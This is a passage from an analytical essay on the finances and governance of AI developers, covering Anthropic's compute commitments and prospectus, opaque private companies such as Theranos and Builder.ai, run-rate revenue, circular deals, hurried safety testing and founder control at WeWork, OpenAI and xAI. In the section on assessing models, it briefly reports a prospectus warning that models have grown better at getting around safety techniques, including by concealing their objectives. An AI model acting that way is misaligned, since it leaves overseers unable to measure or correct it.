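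Founders may also refuse the gamble because they dislike risk. Most people would rather have $100 million for certain than a one-in-five chance of $2 billion. The legal scholars Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that venture investors try to overcome this caution. A fund that needs a few enormous successes wants founders to aim for them, so its managers offer in return a chance to sell some shares early, job security and a soft landing if the company fails. These promises leave a founder with much less to lose from a reckless plan. The fund's managers also have a convex payoff, because they keep part of the profits and do not pay back the losses.

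### Bills for computing power

Anthropic is also under pressure from spending commitments that would remain even if its share price halved. It has agreed to buy or lease $900.9 billion of computing power and related infrastructure, with $70.7 billion of that due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

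Reported totals were much smaller only weeks earlier, partly because the company has kept signing contracts since. In September it expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, according to the confidential prospectus reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. In the week between the public prospectus and its first amendment, the commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, and the amended total was $895.4 billion. Rijo (2026) describes the changes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

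Journalists also counted Anthropic's planned compute spending differently. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud services, where Anthropic pays to use other companies' data centres, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips included. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) starts from $417 billion and adds up to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as leases.

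Some of the commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total comes from contracts that somebody can still end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting financing or permits, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves roughly $680 billion firm. Another $150 billion to $175 billion is outside the total because the contracts for it set no fixed price.

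Third-quarter sales were $17 billion in the amended accounts, an annual rate of $68 billion. Computing bills are slightly higher than that for the next year, then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If sales keep growing as they have, they will pass that annual rate within two quarters. If sales stay flat, Anthropic will take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. With the $131 billion it already had and up to $107 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale, it would have at most $526 billion. Computing bills for the same period are $452 billion, which leaves about $75 billion for salaries, taxes and everything else over more than four years. Anthropic could probably survive that by ending some contracts and selling more shares, but a lasting fall in sales would be much more dangerous.

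Customers could quickly cause such a fall. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. So far, growth has made its fixed bills easier to cover. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) calculates that computing costs fell from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of it a year later, because sales grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. If sales shrank, the fixed bills would take up a larger share of revenue.

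One reason to take the risk of signing early is that buying late is expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, which costs it considerably more than capacity under long contracts. This spending was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. (The 11 percent margin in the previous section was an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs.) Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, which means it expects to do better nine times in ten. If it still follows that rule, it has left itself a good deal of room for growth to fall short of its forecasts. But outsiders can't check those forecasts, and most of the contracts were signed after he said this.

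The bills matter for safety because they make delay more expensive. Next year they come to nearly $6 billion a month, whether or not a new model is ready. Holding a model back costs less than that, since customers keep using the old ones and researchers can run tests on the spare computers. But if sales of the new model were going to pay for the capacity, each month of delay widens the gap between revenue and the bills.

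### The case for being rich

Defenders of high valuations can answer much of this argument by pointing out that a company is most likely to skip a test when it is about to run out of money. If Tarnwood has four months of cash left, it can't spend two of them on testing, and a lower valuation would have left it with even less. SSI is the best example of a company with plenty of money. It has billions of dollars from investors, so it can do research without customers waiting for a release. A company that had to justify itself by this year's sales could not work that way.

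Anthropic is also in a strong position, even with its commitments. The $131 billion it had before the listing would have covered its computing bills for almost two years at next year's rate without any sales, and it was already delaying the training of a new model when it filed to go public. Duong and Pescetto's results are also consistent with the defence, because the moderately overvalued companies in their sample used their position to invest. If high prices are going to make some AI companies rich, it is better for the careful ones to be among them.

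I find this persuasive about companies that would otherwise be poor, but less so about a company whose managers know that its price is wrong, because every dollar they raise at that price increases what they have to deliver. Companies also tend to spend cheap money. Jensen recalls that around 2000 telecommunications companies spent billions on fibre-optic cable, over 90 percent of which nobody ever used.

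Cash also protects a company better than it protects its shareholders. Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for two months, and worried investors cut its $1.5 trillion valuation by 10 percent. The company would have almost as much cash as before, but its shareholders would be $150 billion poorer, and its own staff would bear about $23 billion of that loss. The company could easily afford the delay, but its people might not choose it, and cash wouldn't stop competitors from continuing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow frontier model development only if the rest of the industry does too.

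### Does a listing make it worse?

After a listing, a company's price is tested every trading day instead of every year or two, and it reports results every quarter. At Anthropic's listing price, the 5 percent penalty that Jensen describes for a disappointing quarter would come to $75 billion. Tallarita's worry about the share price is a prediction about this pressure. Amodei replied that Anthropic will not bend to business or political pressure.

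Investors have already shown some dislike of delay. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei published an essay in September 2026 urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. One day's trading proves little, and the analyst Gil Luria thought that investors might not mind such appeals, because the companies were not saying that they would stop training models or buying computing power. If he is right, investors will tolerate calls for caution but react badly to an actual slowdown.

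Research on listed and private companies gives Tallarita some support. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Those that listed went on to produce inventions that were less original and lost some of their best inventors, though they also hired new ones and bought more technology from outside. Neither study measured safety, but safety research, like invention, costs money now and benefits the company later, if at all.

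A listing also removes some pressures. The company no longer faces a down round that could make founders lose control, staff can sell shares and spread their risk, and the public gets audited accounts. Outside shareholders also can't vote out Anthropic's management, because the company has given its founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and a trust the right to choose most of the board. Investors who want faster releases can only sell their shares or complain, so pressure is more likely to come from employees, whose wealth moves with the share price.

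OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing now "ill-advised" and put it off until at least 2027. He agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace itself so that society has time to adapt. In November he described the rivalry between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that the moment called for more caution. He may think that shareholders would make caution harder, but he did not say so in these remarks, and a company may have other reasons to wait, such as a weak market for new shares. Staying private would relieve only part of the pressure, because OpenAI still has to raise money from investors who expect its value to rise, and staying private does not slow its competitors.

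## Business models that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI postponed its listing, which also postponed when it must publish its accounts. Until a company files a public prospectus, most people know only what it chooses to announce and what journalists find out.

A company can be opaque about its finances, its technology or its safety practice, and open about the others. Tarnwood, for example, might let anybody try its model for free but never publish a sales figure. Finances are the easiest to check, because an auditor with access to the books and bank statements can confirm most sales and debts. Checking technology takes more skill, but an engineer can often find out whether a machine works by trying it. Safety practice is the hardest to check, because a careless company that has been lucky may have the same record as a careful one for years.

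When a company is opaque, outsiders can't tell whether it is honest, so investors and customers don't reward it for being honest.

### Why private companies escape scrutiny

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids people to lie about important facts when shares change hands, or to mislead buyers by omitting them. The rule applies to Tarnwood as much as to any listed company. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) explains why it has so little effect on private companies.

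Private start-ups publish very little. A company that sells shares privately to institutions and wealthy people doesn't have to give them a fixed set of facts, so the two sides negotiate over information, and a company whose shares are in high demand can refuse to provide it. Investors in one of Uber's late funding rounds reportedly got no financial information beyond a list of risks. Employees are in an even weaker position, because the company must give them financial statements only if it grants staff more than $10 million of shares or options in a year. Even a large company may not have to report publicly. The law once required regular public reports from any company with 500 registered shareholders, but in 2012 Congress raised the limit to 2,000 and stopped counting employees paid in shares.

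Private shares also lack an efficient price, one that quickly reflects new information about the company, because months can pass without a sale. Sceptics can't bet against the company by selling borrowed shares, as they can in the stock market, so optimistic investors set the price. Pollman reports that Morgan Stanley's funds valued the software company Palantir at $4.4 billion while the same bank's advisers predicted it would list at nine times that value.

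Without such a price, investors will find it very hard to bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many investors at once. Suppose a listed company's lie lifts its shares from $40 to $50, and they fall back to $40 on the day the truth comes out. Lawyers notice the drop and can use it to estimate the loss at about $10 a share. American courts presume that everyone who bought in between relied on a price that reflected the lie, so buyers of ten million shares can together claim $100 million. At Tarnwood, lawyers would see no such drop. An angel investor, a fund and an employee bought different shares in different years after hearing different things, and each would have to prove that the lie misled them. The company may have no money left by then, and venture investors seldom sue because it hurts their reputation with founders.

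Venture investors are professionals, and they sometimes manage to protect themselves. Pollman gives the example of HeadSpin, a software company that was reported to be returning $95 million after an internal review found irregularities. But she points out that staff, customers and people whose pension funds buy start-up shares lack the access that investors have, and that investors who discover a fraud may prefer to conceal it.

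The slide from optimism into deception that Jensen describes can also last longer in a private company, as Pollman points out, because there are no quarterly figures to give outsiders a chance to notice. (How often it ends in fraud is a question for a later section.)

### Theranos

Theranos hid its finances, its technology and the danger to its customers. Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford at nineteen to develop a portable machine that would run medical tests on a drop of blood. She raised more than $700 million, and investors came to value the company at over $9 billion. Employees told the Wall Street Journal that Theranos ran most of its tests on machines bought from other manufacturers, and that the few it ran on its own machines were unreliable. The SEC found that Holmes and another executive had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when the company took in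 barely $100,000.

At Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes kept information in compartments so that only she had the whole picture. Many venture firms asked how the technology worked and declined to invest when she would not give details. The company still raised money, much of it from wealthy people outside the field.

Patients were in a much worse position than the investors, because they had no reason to ask for the machine's test data and no way to get it. One woman testified that a Theranos result made her believe she was miscarrying when her pregnancy was healthy. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own machines, long after doctors and patients had acted on them.

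In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A judge later sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. A second jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, of defrauding both groups. Even in a case this plain, prosecutors found it easier to prove that Holmes had deceived investors than that she had deceived patients.

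### Revenue that may not come back

Elizabeth Holmes overstated Theranos's revenue about a thousandfold. An AI start-up can exaggerate much more subtly, because investors value it on figures that have no fixed definition.

Software companies traditionally report annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions that customers have committed to. Investors pay a high multiple of it because most subscribers renew. Many AI companies charge by use instead and report a run-rate, which scales up a recent period's figures to a full year. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, notes that standard accounting rules do not define run-rate revenue, and that some companies calculate it from bookings (orders) and others from sales.

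Suppose a start-up called Tarnwood takes in $6 million in March: $1 million from subscriptions, $2 million from customers who pay by use, and $3 million from a bank for a custom model that it will buy only once. Multiplying the month's total by twelve gives an annual run-rate of $72 million. Over the next year, however, Tarnwood will collect $12 million from subscribers, $24 million from pay-by-use customers if they keep up their use, and nothing more from the bank. The total will be $36 million, or $24 million if use falls by half. Although every payment in March was real, it would be misleading to call the $72 million "recurring revenue". An investor who pays twenty times recurring revenue would value the company at $1.44 billion on that figure and $240 million on subscriptions alone.

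Some companies go further and create the sales themselves. Pollman describes how Hampton Creek, a food start-up, secretly bought its own products from supermarket shelves and included those purchases in the sales figures it used to raise venture capital.

Companies also differ in how they count sales through a partner. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model in a cloud company's online store and the cloud company keeps $25, the developer might report $100 (gross) or $75 (net). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* raises this question about Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and warns investors not to compare the developer's run-rate directly with an ordinary software company's revenue.

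Anthropic's own run-rate rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in late May, an increase that was hard to believe. Until October, outsiders could not have known whether the figure was inflated. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the prospectus showed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion a year, so the run-rate turned out to be sound.

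### Deals that go in a circle

In a circular deal, a company's supplier is also its investor, so the money it spends is partly the supplier's own.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, which spends all the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its cash back, records $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and owns the shares as well. The developer gets chips and a higher valuation. The sales are real, and the deal may work out well for both companies if the developer's customers eventually pay enough for what the chips produce. But outsiders will probably take the $10 billion of sales as a sign of demand, even though the chip maker supplied the money. If the customers don't come, the chip maker will lose sales just as its shares in the developer lose value.

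SSI's deal with Nvidia partly follows this pattern. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, examines a year in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. Similarly, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models. These purchases of computing power are real and enormous, but they make it hard to judge how much any of the companies would sell if the others stopped investing.

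A circular deal can also be a sham, in which two companies bill each other roughly equal amounts so that both appear to grow. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the British start-up Builder.ai had done this for years with VerSe, an Indian media company. VerSe denied it.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) explains the opacity. A technology company that wants a data centre often has a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrow the money and build it. The technology company promises to rent the building and may guarantee the loan, but the debt stays off its own balance sheet.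 The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies now have more than $4 trillion of debts and such commitments. It is concerned about the stability of the financial system and does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. But an ordinary shareholder has little chance of assessing commitments that a central bank finds hard to assess.

### How Anthropic lost $80 billion while taking in cash

Even published accounts can confuse readers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, but its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

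Most of the loss comes from notes that investors can convert into shares. Suppose an investor lends Tarnwood $100 million and may take two million shares, at $50 each, instead of repayment. If the shares rise to $500, the investor's claim is worth $1 billion. Under the accounting rules for such notes, Tarnwood must record the $900 million increase in its debt as a loss, although it has paid out no money. Once the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts, and the other shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller percentage of the company.

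Changes of this kind in the value of Anthropic's financing account for $72.4 billion of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Tully also excludes share-based pay and some other non-cash items, which leaves an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, about 10 percent of revenue. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings and had around $3.45 billion of the cash left.

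The adjusted profit also deserves some suspicion, because pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders and companies choose which items to leave out. In the third quarter, about $2.4 billion of costs separated Anthropic's adjusted profit from its operating loss under the standard rules. All these figures are correct, but someone who sees only one could conclude that Anthropic is collapsing or comfortably profitable.

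### People and ordinary software sold as AI

Customers of an AI service usually see only the result, so they can't tell whether a model, a simple program or a person produced it. Nate, an American shopping app, promised to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million. According to the indictment, contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand, and the share the app completed automatically was effectively zero. The prosecutors allege that he kept this figure from most of his staff and called it a trade secret. Nate ran out of money in 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

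Nate's customers received their shopping, but the alleged lie mattered to investors because it implied lower costs. If each order takes $1.50 of paid human labor, ten million orders cost $15 million. Software might handle them for a few hundred thousand dollars, and only a business with costs that low could justify the price of an AI company.

Builder.ai sold custom apps that it said an AI assistant called Natasha helped to assemble, and it raised around $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that human engineers did most of the work. The company became insolvent in May 2025, after cutting its figure for the previous year's sales from about $220 million to roughly a quarter of that. American prosecutors asked for its financial records. Former employees told the technology writer Gergely Orosz that the company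 had built real AI tools alongside a large human workforce, and they denied a story, spread after the insolvency, that 700 Indian engineers had pretended to be the AI. Builder.ai seems to have exaggerated its automation, but its overstated sales contributed more to its collapse.

The leading developers would find this kind of deception very difficult, since millions of people use their models every day and outside researchers test them. But outsiders can't examine technology that a company has not released, and SSI has released nothing.

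### Why a rushed safety test looks like a careful one

AI developers commonly publish reports on how they tested a new model. Experts can criticise the methods, which makes a report much better than publishing nothing. But the most important finding is often that the tests revealed no serious danger, and a company can truthfully report that after very little work.

Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous flaw. Tarnwood's six-week test finds such a flaw nine times in ten, and a two-week version finds it three times in ten.

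| | Six-week test | Two-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test finds nothing | 82% | 94% |
| Chance of a flaw when the test finds nothing | 2.4% | 15% |

When both models pass their tests, the one that had the short test is about six times as likely to be dangerous as the other, even though both reports contain the same sentence saying that the tests found nothing. The hurried company also gets clean results more often, because its short test misses more. For a reader who knows nothing else, a clean result is therefore slight evidence that the company hurried.

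To tell careful safety testing from careless testing, a reader would have to know how long the testers worked, what they skipped, how hard they tried to make the model misbehave and whether anybody overruled them. Only insiders know most of this. Using the product doesn't settle the question either. People soon notice a chatbot that gives bad answers, but if a flaw causes an accident once in fifty years on average, a careless company has about an 82 percent chance of having no such accident in its first decade.

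Even insiders can find AI models hard to assess. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". The company isn't hiding the answer, but its own uncertainty makes the business harder for outsiders to check, since they have less access to the models.

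### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Anthropic's prospectus is a good test of whether disclosure makes a company transparent, because few companies have disclosed so much. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the risk factors make up about 30 percent of the document.

The prospectus gave outsiders a great deal of financial information they had lacked. PitchBook (2026) had identified five gaps in what outsiders needed to know to justify the $965 billion valuation. One was the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook estimated it at 44 percent and calculated that a margin below 35 percent would cut the company's fair value by at least 70 percent. The prospectus gave investors actual costs to use instead of such estimates. It also showed that 11,900 businesses were each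 spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter because the October document only covered results through June. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts and that the figures would probably come with the next amendment. They did, a week later and more than two weeks before trading began. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports slower growth and a return to an operating loss. The rules required Anthropic to publish bad results that a private company could have kept to itself.

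But no accounts could verify the part of the price that depends on future results. PitchBook calculated that justifying the May valuation would require between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030.

Anthropic was frank about safety by business standards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company acknowledged some of its own staff share. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could undermine that work. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

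Mowshowitz, who read the same pages, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend, mostly as an ordinary technical matter. Both readings can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a company selling shares but mild for one whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's business plan expects the company to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to do the work of improving AI, which may matter more than any of the warnings.

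Chakravorti objects instead that the prospectus covers what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm the company's products could do to everybody else. He compared it with his register of 103 AI risks, drawn up with the charity Oxfam, and found that it never mentions the loss of skill among workers who lean on AI and mentions overreliance only once, in passing. Some of his examples are unfair to Anthropic, which had nothing to do with a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, a tool that dulled the skills of Polish doctors or the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. But he is right about the purpose of a prospectus. Legislators designed it for people who might lose money on shares, so a harm that never affects the company's accounts has no natural place in it. He proposes a second document for the public, one of several new disclosure duties that a later section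 covers.

A more basic weakness is that risk factors list what could go wrong without showing how likely it is or how well the company guards against it. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to mention everything. The SEC does not vouch for the contents either, and by law the cover must state that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. So a reader can finish all 69,800 words without learning whether Anthropic's last safety test was thorough or hurried.

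Listing gives shareholders a stronger check on the company than the text itself. Anthropic's shares now have a daily price, sceptics can bet against them, and most of Pollman's obstacles to a class action are gone. A lie about safety could become very expensive if the share price moved when the truth came out. But a lie that hurt only outsiders might never affect the price, and those outsiders could not bring a shareholder lawsuit.

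### When secrecy is reasonable

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A developer that published its training methods would hand years of costly research to rivals, including some that care less about safety. Details of how a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would help attackers. Test questions lose their value once they are public, because developers can train their models to answer them.

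These reasons justify keeping only particular facts from particular people. Nvidia saw SSI's confidential research before investing, and an auditor can examine a company's customers without publishing their names. Safety testing can be done the same way if outside evaluators work inside the company and report their conclusions but not its methods. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators even if its competitors do not.

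A company can let outsiders test whether its product works without revealing the design. Theranos could have let a hospital laboratory run a thousand blood samples through its machine and compare the results with the hospital's own, and competitors would have learned nothing about how the machine worked.

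## Founders whom nobody can overrule

Directors and large investors can often see problems that the public can't. If one of Tarnwood's directors learns that the company has cut its safety tests from six weeks to two, she can object, but she needs votes to change the decision. Under founder control, the founders have those votes and can decide what the board or the shareholders do, whatever share of the company they own.

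### How founders keep control

The simplest way for founders to avoid being overruled is to choose most of the board. If they pick three of Tarnwood's five directors, the other two can't dismiss the founders or order more tests. Investors usually negotiate vetoes over particular events, such as a sale of the company. But Dyck, Fang and colleagues point out in *Venture Fraud* (2026) that a veto can only block an action, while a board majority can initiate one, even in situations that nobody foresaw when the investors signed. A director who wants four more weeks of testing can't get them by using a veto over a sale.

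Founders can also give themselves shares with extra votes, usually in a late funding round or at the stock market listing. Suppose Tarnwood has 80 million shares by then, and the founders own 8 million of them, or 10 percent. If each of their shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the founders have 80 million votes and everybody else has 72 million, which gives the founders 53 percent of the votes. With ten-vote shares, any stake above one eleventh (9.1 percent) is enough for a majority. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls 60 percent of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

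Some founders are very hard to remove even though they control neither the board nor the shareholder vote. Staff may have joined because of them, and customers and lenders may trust nobody else at the company. According to the law review article *Corporate Adolescence*, investors who have tied their fortunes to a founder don't want to interfere with what looks like the company's best chance. No prospectus can state how much of this informal power a founder has, and directors may find out only when they try to dismiss the founder.

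When founders keep control of a company but own less of it, they bear less of the loss from a wasteful decision. A new headquarters, for example, might cost Tarnwood $100 million more than it is worth to the business but give the founders $20 million worth of comfort and prestige. When they owned 41 percent of the company, their share of the loss would have been $41 million, so they would have refused. At 10 percent, their share is $10 million, so they gain $10 million overall.

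Safety decisions work the same way. Founders with a 10 percent stake in Tarnwood bear only $4 million of the $40 million cost of a two-month delay, and $100 million of the $1 billion cost of an accident. Other shareholders bear the rest, which makes it easier for founders to pay for safety but also to take careless risks.

### Why founder control has spread

Investors controlled 60 percent of start-up boards after the second funding round in 2003 but only 25 percent in 2013, according to research by Ewens and Malenko that Dyck and colleagues replicated and extended. On many of the other boards neither side had a majority, but bargaining power had shifted towards founders. Private capital had become plentiful and start-ups cheaper to build, so founders needed investors less, and investors had to compete for the best companies. When five funds want to lead the same round, the founder can choose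 the one that asks for the least power.

High valuations, which let founders give up fewer shares, strengthen them further. Valuation on potential and founder control are therefore not separate misfortunes that sometimes strike the same company. The enthusiasm that produces the price also weakens the people who might have questioned it. (Dyck and colleagues also found more fraud at companies with founder-controlled boards, which the next section examines.)

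AI developers spend billions on chips, so low costs can't explain their founders' power. Needing that much money ought to give investors the upper hand. Investors haven't gained it over the best-known founders, presumably because so many of them want to provide the money.

### For and against

In 2006 Yahoo offered $1 billion for Facebook (now Meta). Peter Thiel, a Facebook director, later recalled that he and another investor on the board had leaned towards selling. Zuckerberg, who was 22, refused, and the company eventually became worth more than a thousand times as much. Defenders of founder control have cases like this in mind. Some of the best decisions look wrong to sensible people for years, and a founder who must win every vote will make fewer of them. Control might also protect a company from habits that researchers have found in companies after they list, such as investing less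 and producing fewer original inventions. Even the Council of Institutional Investors, which asked SpaceX to give all its shares equal votes, concedes in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value.

Zuckerberg's control also meant that nobody could stop him when he later spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality. The spending has produced little so far.

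Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that Elon Musk's control of SpaceX should worry even people who think he is the best person to make it valuable. He may not share that value fairly, and the company's charter lets him take for himself business opportunities that come to SpaceX. He may also no longer be the best person at 74 or 84. He can sell most of his shares and keep control, which would leave him with much less to lose from a bad decision. He can also spend his time elsewhere, as he did while running Tesla, when he bought Twitter and later worked for the American government.

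Shareholders arguably consent to these terms, since they know them when they buy and can pay less or stay away if they dislike them. SpaceX raised $75 billion from people who did neither. But the people whom an AI product might harm never agreed to the terms.

Founder control matters for safety because nobody can stop the founders from doing something reckless, but investors also can't push them into it.

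| | Others can overrule the founders | Nobody can overrule the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Founders want caution | Investors may force an early release | They can delay for as long as the money lasts |
| Founders want speed | The board may insist on tests | They can release when they like |

How founder control affects safety depends on what the founders want, and on whether they will still want it in ten years, by which time they may have become rich, fallen behind a rival or changed their minds. Control makes good companies safer and bad ones more dangerous, but these effects may not cancel out. If a careful developer delays a dangerous model, a competitor can release a similar one, whereas a careless developer can cause an accident on its own. However, a careful company can also develop safety methods that others copy.

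The founders' freedom also has limits that don't appear in any charter. They still need cash, computers and staff.

### WeWork

WeWork signed long leases on offices, refitted them and rented them out for short periods, so it owed rent for years whether or not tenants came. Its chief executive, Adam Neumann, held shares with extra votes, which gave him a majority. His investors showed little wish to restrain him. *Corporate Adolescence* reports that Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, toured the headquarters for twelve minutes before agreeing to invest $4.4 billion, and that many people blame the later collapse partly on Son's opinion that Neumann should pursue even wilder ideas. Neumann started a school and a chain of short-term apartments while the offices were still losing money.

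WeWork also rented space in buildings he partly owned, and it gave a firm he controlled $5.9 million in shares for the trademark "We". He returned the shares after an outcry.

The prospectus drew public attention to these arrangements in August 2019. Bankers had talked of a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion, but WeWork could not find buyers even at $10 billion. Neumann stepped down as chief executive that September. He still had the votes to refuse, but the company was running out of cash and investors would not supply more with him in charge. As part of a rescue, SoftBank offered him a package worth up to $1.7 billion, and he gave up control. By March 2020 the company's valuation was $2.9 billion.

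Neumann and his largest investor both wanted to grow as fast as possible, so his control did not protect a long-term plan from impatient investors. He was overruled only when money ran short. That came late, but most of the damage was financial and fell on investors, landlords and staff. A careless AI developer could hurt many other people before its money ran out, and one with $131 billion in the bank might not run short for years.

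### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had almost none of Neumann's formal power, and on paper few chief executives in the industry were easier to dismiss. He owned no shares directly, and investors had no votes. A charity controlled the company, and the charity's six directors had no shareholders to answer to. Their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI that benefits humanity.

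On Friday, November 17, four directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, who later founded SSI, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, another founder, lost his post as chair of the board and resigned from the company.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and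 Microsoft gained a non-voting seat.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation at the start of the year. Altman's removal might have ended the sale, and the shares could have become nearly worthless if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft. Nobody can say how many people signed because of the money. Employees also admired Altman, resented the lack of an explanation and feared that the board would destroy a company they believed in. If the board had prepared better and published its evidence, it might have kept some of them on its side.

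The dispute was about trust as well as safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner put more emphasis on safety in a podcast interview that May. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which left directors unable to judge how well those processes worked. The two accounts are compatible, since a board can lose trust in someone partly because of what he tells it about safety.

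The board had every legal power it needed and lost within five days, because it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff, and Microsoft had offered them somewhere else to go. Tarnwood's directors would face the same difficulty if they dismissed its founders a month before employees could sell their shares. A high valuation can give a founder's allies a reason to defend him that no charter mentions. (OpenAI has since changed its structure, and a later section deals with that.)

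### Musk's control of xAI

Early in 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla before he would build it into a leader in AI, "but not so much that I can’t be overturned". At SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, he has made sure that nobody can overturn him.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both purchases as deals between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX listed its shares in June.

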